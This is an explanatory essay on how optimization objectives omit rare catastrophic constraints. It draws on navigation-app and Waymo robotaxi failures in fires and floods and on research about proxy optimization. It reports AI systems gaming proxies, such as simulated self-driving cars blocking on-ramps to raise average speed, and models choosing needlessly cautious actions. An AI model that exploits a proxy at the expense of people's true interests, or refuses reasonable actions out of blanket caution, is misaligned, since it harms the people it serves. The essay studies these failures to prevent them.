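# Finding the rare, catastrophic constraints that an objective leaves out

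## What an objective leaves out

An objective is the quantity that designers build a system to maximize or minimize, together with any limits they write beside it. In a route planner, the program inside a navigation app, that quantity is usually travel time. The planner adds up the minutes it expects on each segment of road and returns the route with the smallest total:

T(route) = sum of *t* over the segments of the route

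Suppose a route planner minimizes total travel time, and a canyon road takes 18 minutes while the highway around the canyon takes 31. The planner returns the canyon road. It does so even when the canyon is on fire, because the sum it minimizes has no term for fire.

A formula closer to what the designer wants would be

C(route) = sum of (*t* + *w* × *f*) over the segments of the route

where *f* is 1 for a burning segment and 0 for any other, and *w* is the number of minutes worth losing to avoid one burning segment. Set *w* to zero and C turns back into T. Leaving fire out of the formula therefore has the same effect as putting it in and pricing it at nothing, and at that price the canyon road wins even if it saves a single second. Fire can also improve a burning road's score, because other drivers leave it and the expected minutes fall, a danger that Los Angeles police warned app users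 about during the wildfires of December 2017.

A context variable is a fact about the situation that can change which action is right, such as whether a road is burning, a bridge has washed out, or an evacuation order is in force. The designer's true objective is what he or she would want on full reflection, and it depends on far more context variables than any formula lists. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this gap by supposing that a person cares about L attributes of the world while the machine's objective refers to only J of them, with J smaller than L. The paper calls the rest "unmentioned attributes" and proves that, under certain conditions, optimizing without them leaves the person worse off without limit.

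A designer who does think of fire still has to choose whether to express it as a weight or a constraint. A weight lets a large enough time saving outweigh the fire, so a planner with *w* set to 60 will send a car through a burning segment to save 61 minutes. A constraint is a condition that an acceptable action must meet, whatever it gains elsewhere; here it would require *f* = 0 on every segment. That is closer to what most people would want, but if every road out of a town crosses a burning segment, a planner with a strict constraint returns no route, even though the driver may need the least bad one.

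### Three gaps and their remedies

A planner can send a car into a fire for three different reasons. The first is an *absent variable*, a context variable that appears nowhere in the system's objective or model. For example, the planner's road database may have columns for length, speed limit and tolls but none for fire. The second is a *missing value*, where the system can represent the variable but its current value is unknown, late or false. The database may have a closure column that still reads "open" because the county doesn't enter the closure until forty minutes after the flames cross the road. The third is a *wrong response*, where the system detects the variable but gives it too little weight or takes the wrong action. The planner may receive the fire report on time but only add ten minutes to the route, as it would for a stalled truck.

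Each of these failures needs a different remedy. If a value is missing, engineers can add sensors, speed up the data feed, or make the planner more cautious when a reading is old. None of this helps if the variable itself is absent, because someone first has to identify it. If the planner responds wrongly to the data, engineers can change a weight, add a constraint or train it differently, and then test the resulting behavior. But even a strict rule against burning roads has no effect when the feed is blank.

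Other papers classify failures differently but for a similar purpose. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes three kinds of accident: those in which the designer wrote the wrong objective, those in which the right objective was impractical to check often, and those in which a system with the right objective acted on poor data or a weak model. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise asks investigators to trace a failure to specification, learning, execution or their interaction before blaming the objective.

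*MolDesignBench* (2026) tests language-model agents that design molecules for a described use, and it sorts their wrong answers by type of error. One type is omission, where the agent never listed a constraint that the scenario implied. Another is misjudgment, where the agent listed a constraint and wrongly judged it satisfied. On generation tasks, 74% of GPT-OSS-120B's wrong answers showed omission, as did 99% of Ether0-24B's. Ether0-24B's misjudgment rate was 0%, but it rarely named a constraint and so had little to misjudge. An agent that learns to list its constraints will probably start misjudging some of them.

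### Why rare and catastrophic together

A condition is "rare" here if the records and test runs behind a system contain few or no cases of it. If one trip in 100,000 meets a burning road, a designer who collects 10,000 trips has about a 90% chance of seeing no such trip. The average travel time over those trips will then be the same whether the planner handles fire well or ignores it.

A "catastrophic" loss is irreparable and dwarfs anything the system gains by doing its task. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) formalize the idea in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*. They start from the value people would get if no one deployed the system, and call any result below it detrimental. A robot that knocks over a vase already falls below that baseline, and they do not want to call a broken vase a catastrophe. So they add a much lower reference point, the value of a course of events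 unrelated to human preferences, and measure how far the system lowers value toward it. They have in mind an agent that undoes the benefits of past human activity, a much larger loss than one car in a canyon. But their baseline also works well for a route planner, where the fair comparison is how the driver would have fared without it.

Designers can manage a hazard that is rare or catastrophic but not both. A street market that closes one road on one Sunday a year is rare, but if the route planner misses it, a few drivers lose ten minutes and complain, and the designer adds a calendar. Driving the wrong way up a motorway is catastrophic, but it has happened so often that every designer knows to forbid it before writing any code. A hazard that is both rare and catastrophic leaves little trace in the data, so designers may not learn of it until it causes an accident.

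This undercuts the usual way of repairing objectives, which is to deploy a system, watch it and patch the objective when something goes wrong. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) observes that most published cases of reward hacking, in which a system exploits a loophole in its objective, were benign, and that designers could typically fix them by changing the objective. But people survived those cases and could study them, so they are weak evidence about a hazard that kills someone the first time it occurs. Systems that learn by trial and error face the same limit. Amodei and colleagues want a cleaning robot to experiment with mopping strategies, but not to try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet.

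### From rowboats to contracts

The difficulty of listing every condition is older than machine learning. The computer scientist John McCarthy called it the qualification problem in *Circumscription* (1980). He wanted programs to reason from common-sense facts written in logic, such as the rule that a person can cross a river in a rowboat. But that rule is true only if the boat has oars and rowlocks, none of them is broken, and they fit each other. One can keep adding qualifications until the rule is almost impossible to apply, and somebody will still think of another.

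McCarthy proposed writing that a boat can cross a river *unless something prevents it*, and letting the program conjecture that the only obstacles are those whose existence follows from the facts at hand. If no leak follows from the facts, the program assumes there is no leak. Logicians call such reasoning non-monotonic because a new fact can cancel an old conclusion. Once told about a leak, for example, the program withdraws its conclusion that the boat can cross. This approach keeps the rules short, but it reproduces the route planner's trouble, since the program also assumes there is no fire unless one follows from the facts at hand. McCarthy wrote that such a conclusion is correct only if the reasoner has taken all the relevant facts into account, and that outside of puzzles one should treat it as a hypothesis.

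McCarthy also considered whether probabilities would do better. In his discussion of the *Missionaries and Cannibals* puzzle, an irritating solver objects that the boat might leak or that a sea monster might swallow it. McCarthy replied that people settle on the normal reading before such possibilities occur to them, so they usually have no list of outcomes on which a sea monster could be marked improbable. The same point distinguishes a missing value from an absent variable, since a planner can record a 5% chance that a road is closed only if its database has a closure column. McCarthy's formalism includes a general category for "something wrong with the boat", and a road database could similarly include a column for any other reason to avoid a road, though somebody would still have to fill it in.

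In February 2026, a modern version of the rowboat example spread across social media. A user told four chat assistants that he wanted to wash his car at a car wash 50 meters away, and asked whether to walk or drive. All four recommended walking, although he needed to bring the car. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) treats the mistake as a case of the frame problem, McCarthy and Patrick Hayes's related puzzle of how a program can tell which facts an action leaves unchanged. The qualification problem seems to fit better, because the assistants overlooked a precondition.

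Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, tested whether models that answer such questions correctly do so because of the hidden constraint. They wrote 100 pairs of everyday questions in which a tiny edit, such as changing a couch to a lamp, removes the constraint and reverses the right answer. All ten models, which newer ones have since overtaken, chose the cautious action in 12% to 39% of trials where nothing called for it, compared with about 10% for human raters. Each model made this error more often than it missed a constraint that did apply. Some of the right answers therefore came from general caution, which can make a planner less useful. Drivers would stop using a planner that avoided every canyon road all summer, even though it would never send a car into a canyon fire.

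Amodei and colleagues described the same problem in systems that learn from rewards and called it "negative side effects". In their example, a robot earns reward for moving a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. They write that an objective covering one aspect of a large environment may implicitly give no weight to the rest, so the robot will probably knock the vase over if that saves even a little time. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot could also damage the electrical sockets or the walls, and it may not be feasible to list every possible disruption. They say the objective should have been closer to "perform task X subject to common-sense constraints on the environment".

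One proposed remedy is to penalize change in general. The designer compares the world as the robot would leave it with the world as it would be had the robot stayed passive, and penalizes the robot for the difference. This might protect vases that nobody listed. It does less for the burning canyon, where the danger is to the car itself. The penalty would keep the car out only if the planner could predict that the fire would destroy it, and for that its model would already need a variable for fire.

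*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) draws on law and economics. In economic theory, the ideal contract specifies what each side owes in every possible state of the world, but nobody writes such contracts. An agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas on Tuesday for $200 looks complete, yet the parties surely did not mean it to require delivery after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or payment for rotten peas. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the argument to language models, for which a complete contract would need a correct reward for every pair of input and output.

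Contracts have gaps for several reasons, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield match most of them to reasons why reward functions go wrong. Sometimes the drafters don't think of a contingency, and sometimes they think of it but decide that the drafting would cost too much or that no court could verify it. Asking drafters what they left out can therefore uncover only the contingencies they thought of. Some parties also leave a gap on purpose and plan to renegotiate once they know more, which is sensible as long as they can survive the first surprise.

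Human contracts work despite their gaps because courts and custom fill them. In the English case of Taylor v. Caldwell (1863), a music hall burned down before the concerts for which a promoter had hired it. The contract had no term about fire, so the court supplied one, holding that both sides' duties depended on the hall's continued existence. Custom fills gaps less visibly. A worker whose contract pays only for moving boxes will still walk around the vase, because if she broke it she would expect to pay for it, lose her job, or feel ashamed. The robot of 2018 had only its reward function, with no court or custom to add the missing term.

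Language models have partly changed that picture, because they can now supply many unwritten terms, often better than lawyers do. *Generative Gap Filling* (Arbel and Hoffman, 2026) masked a negotiated term in real contracts and asked lay people, practicing lawyers and language models to predict it. Lay people recovered the term about half the time, twice the rate of chance, while lawyers recovered it 59% of the time and models 88%. The models' rate fell to about 60% where the parties had agreed on something unusual, so they may be less reliable on rare conditions. The study also made the task easier by giving each reader a scenario that would trigger the missing clause, much like saying that the music hall has burned and asking who pays. Someone looking for a variable that an objective leaves out has to think of the fire first.

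Agents do worse when they have to notice the gap themselves. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested 16 models on 205 simulated phone tasks with requirements that the user never stated. For example, a request to delete old documents to free up space tacitly excludes active projects and files without a backup. The best model met every requirement in 48.3% of scenarios. The test is deliberately hard, because it excludes any scenario that all the frontier models in its screening passed. Agents commonly erred by acting on what they saw at the start without looking up facts within their reach, so they created their own missing values. *TREK* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 agents on trip planning. The best, GPT-5.6, met travelers' unstated needs on 46.3% of the tasks where they applied, but passed every other kind of check at least 86.7% of the time.

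### Where a missing constraint can come from

If the machine cannot reliably supply a missing constraint when it acts, somebody has to find the constraint beforehand. Elicitation is any procedure that gets an unstated constraint from people, data or models so that a designer can write it down.

A designer can start by asking experts. A fire captain knows which canyon roads trap cars, and structured questions can draw out more than casual conversation. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026), for example, includes a guided workflow for working out which outcomes a task should count. But people often recognize a bad plan more easily than they can state the rule it breaks, so a designer can also show them several plans with nearly equal scores and ask why they reject one. Another method is to search simulated worlds for one in which the planner's best route ends badly, which works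 only if the simulator can represent fire. Recorded behavior also reflects constraints that nobody thought to mention, as when local drivers keep taking the 31-minute highway on dry, windy days. Finally, language models are trained on many accounts of things going wrong, so a designer can ask one what the objective has left out.

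## App and robotaxi failures in fires and floods

Navigation apps and robotaxis have encountered burning roads, flooded streets and a collapsed bridge. Five U.S. cases between 2017 and 2026 are documented well enough to compare. Companies seldom publish these systems' objectives, so outsiders usually have to infer from a system's behavior what its objective left out.

### Los Angeles, December 2017

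On December 6, 2017, the Skirball Fire burned beside Interstate 405 in the Sepulveda Pass, and the authorities closed parts of the freeway, which connects the San Fernando Valley with the job centers on the west side of Los Angeles. Thousands of drivers therefore looked for another way through the hills, and some of them followed Google Maps or Waze, both navigation apps owned by Google.

Each app computes routes with its own proprietary formula. LAist's *LAPD warns navigation apps sent drivers into Skirball Fire zone* (2017) lists variables like speed, distance, traffic, and a preference for main roads over small neighborhood streets. Waze had a reputation for giving very high priority to short trips and less to main roads. Residents along the pass had complained for years that Waze sent heavy traffic through their narrow canyon roads, and city councilman Paul Krekorian had tried unsuccessfully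 to get the company to drop some of the smaller streets from its routes.

The apps had no direct way to detect a fire. Waze relied largely on information from its users, and also got road closures from city agencies and a team of local map editors. The closure reports arrived slowly. Representatives of the Los Angeles Department of Transportation said a report started with officers in the field and went through several checks before it reached Waze. The department had no such arrangement with Google Maps, which took some of its alerts from Waze. Nobody sent the apps the boundaries of the evacuation zone.

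According to USA Today's *Waze sent commuters toward California wildfires, drivers say* (2017), when Waze detected gridlock on a route, it moved drivers to quieter streets, even if those streets were quiet because people had fled. On the Wednesday morning, one of the newspaper's reporters asked Waze for a route to the Getty Center museum and got directions through Bel Air that turned onto Bellagio Road, which led toward the fire. A police officer at the intersection was turning drivers back, but the app showed neither the roadblock nor the fire. LAist is more careful about the cause, writing only that the software could have favored roads in the path of the flames because they were empty. Confirming the cause would require the companies' routing data for that morning.

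The police department warned drivers not to use navigation apps to leave the fire zone. Officials said some people had followed the apps into neighborhoods that were burning and under evacuation orders. LAist, USA Today and Carrier Management, an insurance trade publication, report no injury to anyone who did so. The officer on Bellagio Road and others like him may have helped prevent injuries.

Waze then closed roads on its map. USA Today reported about 110 closed road segments and the locations of 16 shelters for Thursday, while Carrier Management reported about 150 segments for the same day. Waze spokeswoman Chelsea Russo said the fires were moving so fast that the company struggled to keep up with their location, and that the police were working from Wednesday morning's information. Waze said that on any given day the app would have shown such neighborhoods as off limits within an hour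 or two. That is quick enough for roadworks, but strong winds were driving these fires. Even on Thursday, the app did not warn drivers that a route might pass near a fire.

The case contains all three gaps. Waze could represent a closed road, but its information was often out of date, so the current value was missing. The evacuation zone was an absent variable, and as far as a user could tell, the fire itself was too. Users could report dangers, but Waze did not always route drivers around them, which is a wrong response. Faster closure reports would have helped only on roads that somebody had already closed.

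On that Thursday, a web search for particular California fires brought up the Google Crisis Map, which used the state's public data to show where they had spread. USA Today found no mention of fire on the routes that Google Maps offered. The designers of Google Maps could have learned from their colleagues that the app was missing a variable for the fires' spread.

### Hickory, North Carolina, September 2022

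The maps in Los Angeles were hours out of date, but a map of Hickory appears to have been wrong for nine years. Part of the town's Snow Creek Bridge collapsed in 2013, and nobody repaired it. On the rainy night of September 30, 2022, Philip Paxson was driving home from his daughter's ninth birthday party through a neighborhood he did not know. Google Maps had given him a route of about 4.3 miles and 10 minutes, according to Mahoning Matters, an Ohio news site. The route crossed the bridge. His Jeep went over the edge and fell about 20 feet into the creek, where he drowned.

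Google could have learned of the collapse from public authorities or from people who used the map. The authorities had little reason to report it, because the bridge had no public owner. Schoenbaum reported for the Associated Press that, according to the state highway patrol, neither local nor state officials maintained the bridge, and the original developer's company had dissolved. In Los Angeles, a field officer at least began the process of getting a closure into the app.

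In a 2023 lawsuit against Google, Paxson's widow, Alicia, alleges that local people had reported the collapsed bridge. The filing includes emails from a Hickory resident who used the map's "suggest an edit" feature in September 2020 to warn that Google was directing drivers over it. Google confirmed in November 2020 that it had received her report and was reviewing it. Alicia Paxson alleges that the company took no further action and that its map still showed the bridge as passable in April 2023, six months after the death. Google expressed sympathy for the family and said it was reviewing the lawsuit. These are one side's allegations, and she also blames several private companies that she says were responsible for the bridge and the land next to it.

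If the allegations are right, Hickory is a case of a missing value. Route planners already record which roads connect, so they can avoid a collapsed bridge without a new variable, but here the record was wrong. A faster data feed would not have helped, because the correction had been in a review queue for two years. Google needed someone to read the report and act on it, or a rule that treated a possible missing bridge as urgent during the review.

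The family's lawyers also suggest that Google could have noticed from its traffic data that no driver had crossed the bridge since 2013. The lack of traffic there could have revealed a closed road, whereas in Los Angeles it may have made streets look fast. An empty road may be clear or impassable, and traffic speed alone can't show which. Nine years without cars is much better evidence of a closed road than a quiet hour is, although a little-used lane might also go a long time without a phone crossing it.

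State troopers found no barriers or warning signs at the edge. Mahoning Matters reports that barricades usually stood there, but vandals had damaged them and they were missing at the time of the crash. A police officer caught the app's mistake on Bellagio Road, but in Hickory the map was wrong, the barricades were gone, and no other safeguard kept the driver from the creek.

### San Antonio, April 2026

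Unlike a navigation app, a robotaxi has sensors that can detect what is on the road ahead. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, began operating in a 60-square-mile area of San Antonio in February 2026. Its cars have no drivers, so the software has to decide how to respond to what the sensors detect.

Waymo's designers had anticipated flooded roads. According to Motor1, a car news site, the cars use sensors to gauge the depth of water, drive through small puddles and divert around deeper water. If one car detects flooding, others nearby can adjust their routes.

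On April 20, 2026, San Antonio's airport received 4.42 inches of rain, making it the third-wettest April day on record there. An empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected "potentially untraversable flood water" and continued at reduced speed, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo had to file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. The flood then carried the car into Salado Creek, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026). Nobody was hurt. Another empty Waymo had become stranded in floodwater in the same city earlier that month.

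Of the five cases, this is the clearest example of a wrong response. Waymo itself reported that the car had detected the flood, so a better flood sensor would not have helped.

The recall report gives neither a cause nor the software's objective. One plausible explanation is that the software slowed down, as it should for a shallow puddle, even though the water's depth was uncertain. Stopping on a fast road is also risky, because the car behind may not stop in time. The recall concerns only "higher speed roadways", which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. If something like this happened, the software balanced the danger of the flood against the risk of stopping, when the designers wanted avoiding the flood to be a constraint.

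Waymo acted on the day of the accident, and its safety board decided on a recall four days later. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles, and the report estimates that all of them had the defect. No car had to be taken to a workshop, because Waymo owns the whole fleet and had already applied an interim remedy to every vehicle on April 20.

That remedy narrowed the cars' operating limits, the places, times and conditions in which they are allowed to run. Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads when and where flooding was more likely. The report describes no change in what a car does once it meets the water, and says the final remedy was still in development. This was a reasonable way to cut the risk within hours, but it relied on the company to predict where a flood might be instead of on the car's sensors to detect it.

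Waymo had restricted its service because of weather before. On Christmas Day 2025 it paused rides in San Francisco because of a National Weather Service flash flood warning (Small, 2025, *Waymo Shut Down San Francisco Robotaxis on Christmas*). Two such warnings, both with a threat level of "considerable", were in effect in the San Antonio area on April 20, according to FOX Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars*. Neither FOX Weather nor the recall report gives the time when the warnings began or when the car met the flood, so the warning may have come too late. Or Waymo may have had the warning, and its rules still allowed an empty car on that road.

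### Atlanta, May 2026

A month later, on May 20, with the new limits in place, an empty Waymo drove onto a flooded road during a storm in Atlanta and got stuck. The car reached the water before the National Weather Service had issued any flash flooding alert, according to TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. Waymo monitors those alerts to plan its operations, but it told the *Atlanta Journal-Constitution* that they were only one of its inputs and that the storm had been unpredicted and rapid.

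Rachael Knudsen, a videographer for the newspaper, was riding in another Waymo that day, and AJC (2026) published her account. Her trip, which usually takes 20 minutes, took two and a half hours. The car first got stuck when it tried to pull over for safety and entered a flooded church parking lot, and a customer service agent had to reverse it out manually. About 15 minutes later it drove into a flooded road at normal speed, jerked, and stopped for five to ten minutes before it pulled itself out. It got stuck a third time under a bridge. Knudsen said the Waymo took the right lane, which held more water, while cars in the left lane were getting through easily.

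Only one Waymo car in Atlanta needed recovery, and a few others were delayed. Knudsen eventually got home in an Uber with a human driver. Waymo suspended service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston, while San Antonio had been without Waymo rides since late April. By May 25 Waymo had suspended service in six cities, according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026).

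Atlanta looks mainly like a case of missing values. The operating limits depended on knowing where floods were likely, and the official alert came late. The car's own sensors should have been the backup, but a car that enters a flooded road at normal speed probably hasn't detected how much water is there. The software may instead have measured the depth and misjudged it, as it seems to have done in San Antonio, and only someone with Waymo's logs could tell which happened.

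At Knudsen's third stop, other cars were getting through on the left, which was good evidence about the depth of the water. A human driver would use that evidence without thinking about it. It is unclear from Knudsen's account whether Waymo's software considers such evidence, but the car did not act on it this time.

The newspaper also asked how a Waymo would respond to a flood not caused by weather, such as one from a broken water main. Waymo did not answer. The question is a good test of the interim remedy, because a burst pipe on a sunny day triggers no weather alert, so a limit that depends on weather would not keep the car away. The car would have only its sensors and its original response to rely on. A reporter found this possible gap by changing the cause of a known hazard and asking whether the safeguard still worked.

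TTNews also quotes Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina who studies automated driving. He called a pause the responsible choice in the short term, but said a robotaxi service eventually has to work in bad weather because the rest of the world keeps running in it. He thought Waymo would need more data on floods, which probably meant a lot of driving, some of it with a human supervisor on board.

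### San Francisco, November 2026

In San Francisco, the cars stopped for water, which caused a different problem. A storm flooded parts of the city on the morning of November 18, 2026. Waymo said it had tracked the storm in advance and reduced the number of cars on the road, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026), an entry in a public register of robot incidents.

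At about 10:20 a.m., water was spouting from manholes at Oak and Cole streets and had flooded two lanes. A Waymo stopped in front of the water. Barmann (2026) reported in *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* that the car was blocking one of the only lanes other drivers could still use. Julia Daniel, who filmed the scene, wrote that the car was in the shallowest of the flooded lanes and that the hazard was getting worse. Campbell (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that several Waymos had caused traffic jams this way.

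A rider named Edward Frazer spent an hour and a half in a Waymo between North Beach and Mission Bay. He wrote that the car had pulled over more than ten times when it met flooded streets. He could no longer reach the company's support line, and guessed that too many people were calling at once. In Atlanta, support agents had twice reversed Knudsen's car out of the water. If Frazer's guess is right, that kind of help runs short in a flood because many cars need it at the same time, and a company that staffs its support line for ordinary days would not discover the shortage until a storm.

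Waymo paused the service around 11 a.m. and kept it off for the rest of the day. The reports describe blocked traffic and stranded riders, but no injuries caused by a robotaxi. Human drivers had trouble too, and at about 10:35 a.m. the fire department reported rescuing two people whose cars were stuck in floodwater at Alemany and Bayshore boulevards.

Stopping was much safer for the car on Oak Street and anyone inside it than driving on, as the San Antonio car had done, but it was a poor choice for everybody behind it. A video can't show whether the software gave the blocked lane too little weight, which would be a wrong response, or had no variable for the fact that this was the last usable lane, which would be an absent variable.

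Some Waymo cars halted in traffic and added to gridlock during a blackout in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, four months before the San Antonio accident. Stopping when conditions look wrong therefore seems to be an older behavior of the system, and there is no direct evidence that Waymo made its cars more cautious after the recall and so reduced the risk of driving into a creek by increasing the risk of blocking traffic. Stopping works well as long as few cars do it at once and there is room to go around them.

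The company acted earlier the next time. On November 22 it announced that it would pause all Bay Area rides from 4 a.m. the next day, citing forecasts of a severe storm, unusually high tides and public safety advisories. The mayor had asked people to avoid nonessential travel, so the pause probably disrupted few trips that week. It also did not require any car to recognize a flood. But relying on such pauses means giving up many safe trips to prevent a few bad ones, and it does not protect against flooding that nobody forecast.

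ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) also reports that California had temporarily banned Waymo's cars from freeways earlier that month. According to the state, three cars had entered an active construction zone, and another had tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were attempting to form a blockade on Interstate 280. Waymo said these incidents involved no injuries or collisions. The blockade resembles a hidden constraint more than a flood does, because software that looks for gaps in traffic would treat a few slow cars with space beside them as a chance to overtake, unless it also represented what the police were trying to do.

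### Why these cases give no failure rate

People knew about the hazard in all five cases. Google had fire data on the web, a Hickory resident had written to Google about the bridge, and Waymo had built a system to detect floods. The failures came from information that arrived late, went to the wrong product, sat in a queue or led to the wrong action. Designers could prevent many such accidents by acting on what people in their organization already know.

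The variables that do look new are more specific than "fire" or "flood", such as whether a car is about to stop in the last open lane, and whether a flood can occur without bad weather. A designer who had listed "avoid deep water" as a constraint could reasonably have thought floods were covered. So a method for finding missing variables has to find the circumstances in which the usual response to a disaster is wrong, not just name the disaster.

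These failures also look more obvious in hindsight than they were. Anyone reading about a collapsed bridge already knows that it matters, but the people who maintain a map have to pick out the one true report from all the others they receive.

These cases can't show how often such systems fail, because they are the ones that got publicity. The evidence from Los Angeles consists largely of a police warning, complaints on Twitter and one reporter's search for a museum. Drivers who turned back at a roadblock, or who followed an app safely around the fire, had nothing to report. The San Francisco stoppage became news partly because a video of it went viral. The Machine Record classes that case as established by press reporting rather than by a regulator's or court's document. The ten timeline entries for that case come from five articles, and counting the entries would overstate the number of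 accidents.

To judge how well a robotaxi handles floods, we also need to know how often it encounters deep water. Waymo told FOX Weather that it provides more than half a million trips a week, or about two million every four weeks. Suppose that one car drives into a flood in that time, which is one failure in two million trips. If only ten of those trips involved deep water, the failure rate in deep water was one in ten, and if 10,000 did, it was one in 10,000. The number of trips is public but the number of encounters with deep water is not, so we can't tell from the accident whether the system handles floods very well or very badly.

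The recall report is better evidence than the news stories, since Waymo had to file it and it records what the car detected. Without it, the San Antonio accident would look like a failure to see the water, and an engineer might have spent months on a better sensor. But the report describes only one event. It doesn't count how often other cars stopped at a flooded road, or how often they slowed, drove through and made it across. Those safe crossings would be the most useful data, because in each one the car made the same mistake but the water happened to be shallow enough.

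## Why optimization makes an omitted hazard worse

A system that optimizes can run into a hazard more often than one that ignores its surroundings. Suppose a driver can take either a main road or a back road to work. On 999 days out of 1,000, the main road takes 30 minutes and the back road takes 40. On the remaining day, a fire burns along the back road. People flee onto the main road and jam it, so it takes 55 minutes, while the back road is nearly empty and takes 22.

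A route planner that minimizes travel time picks the faster road each day. Compare it with a crude rule that ignores travel times and always picks the main road:

| | Each ordinary day | Fire day | Total for 1,000 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always take the main road | 30 min | 55 min | 30,025 min |
| Take the faster road | 30 min | 22 min | 29,992 min |

The planner and the rule choose the same road on 999 days. On the fire day, the planner drives into the fire and records a 33-minute saving. That one trip accounts for its entire advantage over the rule, about two seconds a day on average.

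A designer who studied all 999 ordinary days couldn't tell whether the planner or the rule would drive into a fire, because both produce identical routes and times on those days. Including the fire day might even mislead the designer. A planner with a variable for fire would take the main road every day and finish with the same total time as the crude rule, so anyone who ranked planners by average time would pick the dangerous planner.

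The frequency of fires explains only part of the danger. The planner's expected harm per day is

*p* × *q* × *D*

where *p* is the chance that the back road is burning, *q* is the chance that a burning back road has the shorter travel time, and *D* is the harm from driving into the fire. In the commute, *p* is 1 in 1,000 and *q* is 1. Suppose instead that the back road burned on 100 days out of 1,000 but both travel times stayed at their usual values. Then *q* would be zero, and the planner would never enter a fire even though fires were a hundred times as common. It would be just as safe if smoke slowed the back road to 60 minutes, and a tester might wrongly conclude that it could recognize fires. The harm therefore depends on how the omitted variable is correlated with the measured ones, and the worst hazards are those that improve the score.

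A careless driver meets the fire less often than the planner does. Someone who takes the back road on a random 5% of days uses it about 50 times in 1,000 days, but meets the fire only about once in 20,000 days. The planner uses the back road once in 1,000 days, always on the day of the fire.

The planner meets the hazard more often when it has more roads to choose from. Suppose there are 20 back roads, and each has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance per day of burning and emptying in this way. At least one burns on about 2% of days, so the planner now drives into a fire about once every 50 days. Navigation apps may have sent drivers onto streets emptied by fire in Los Angeles in 2017, and an app that searched more streets would have found more of them.

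*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives a general definition of reward hacking. The objective that a designer writes down is a proxy for the true one. The proxy is reasonable if it correlates positively with the true objective over the situations and actions that arise under some existing way of behaving, called the base policy. Optimizing such a proxy counts as reward hacking if the result does worse on the true objective than the base policy did.

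In one simulation, a few self-driving cars help regulate traffic among human drivers. Average speed is a good proxy for short commutes as long as everyone drives normally. But self-driving cars that maximize average speed block the on-ramps, so highway traffic flows freely while the cars on the ramps wait indefinitely. Human drivers almost never stop on a ramp for good, so no one could tell from their trips that average speed can be high even when some commutes never end.

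The invented commute is an extreme version. If the base policy is to take the main road every day, travel time correlates perfectly with the true objective, because a shorter trip on the main road is always better. The driver's record contains no trip on the back road during a fire.

### Trading away what the objective omits

The planner in the commute example only reacts to a fire and can't start one. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study a machine that itself uses up the things its objective leaves out.

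People value L attributes and always prefer more of each, but the machine's proxy rises with only J of them. All L attributes share a resource limit, expressed as a function C that rises with each attribute and cannot exceed zero. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

Theorem 1 concerns where this process ends. If the machine keeps improving its proxy and the world settles into some final state, every unmentioned attribute is at its lowest possible value in that state. The proof is short:

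1. Suppose the world has settled, but one unmentioned attribute is still above its minimum.
2. The machine could lower that attribute slightly. This would free some of the resource, because cost rises with every attribute.
3. It could then spend the freed resource on an attribute that its proxy does mention, and the proxy score would go up.
4. So the proxy had not reached its highest value, and the world had not settled after all.

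Their main example is a system that ranks posts for users. The total value is the sum of four things people care about equally: ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The squares of the four numbers can't add up to more than 100, a limit that represents finite attention and screen space. The designers include revenue and engagement quality in the proxy but leave out diversity, which is costly to measure, and well-being, which is extremely hard to measure.

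Suppose that revenue and engagement quality start at 1 each and diversity and well-being start at 7 each, with zero as the lowest possible value. The squares add up to 100, and the total value is 16. As the system shifts resources toward the two attributes in its proxy, the total value at first rises, reaching 20, the most that the limit allows, when all four attributes are at 5. Anyone who watched only this stage would think the system was working well. But the proxy score is only 10 and can still rise to about 14.1, so the system continues until revenue and engagement quality are about 7.1 each and the other two are at zero. The total value is then about 14.1, which is less than at the start.

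Theorem 1 alone doesn't show that the final state is bad, since people might not care much about what they lost. Theorem 2 adds a condition on the set of states that the resource limit allows and that people value at some level *u* or more. If this set is compact (bounded and including its own edges) for every *u*, then optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually pushes value down to *u* or below, no matter how low *u* is, provided that an unmentioned attribute can fall far enough. Without compactness, there is no such guarantee. Compactness here means roughly that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either undesirable or beyond the resource limit. This tends to hold when each attribute matters less the more of it people already have.

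In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth argues that compactness is too weak in one way and too strong in another. In his example, people value the sum of two features, *x* and *y*, but the proxy counts only *x*. Neither feature can fall below zero, and the resource limit is 2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20. Optimization lowers the sum from 6 to about 4.25 if both features start at 3, but raises it from 4 to about 4.25 if both start at 2. The set is compact in both cases, and people gain in the second because *y* can't fall below zero.

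Neth considers compactness too strong because it fails whenever there is a limit to how bad things can get, and a proxy can still do harm in such a world. This seems the more important objection for a lethal hazard. A car fire is a limited loss, and designers have good reason to prevent it whether or not value could fall without limit.

### A complete list can still fail

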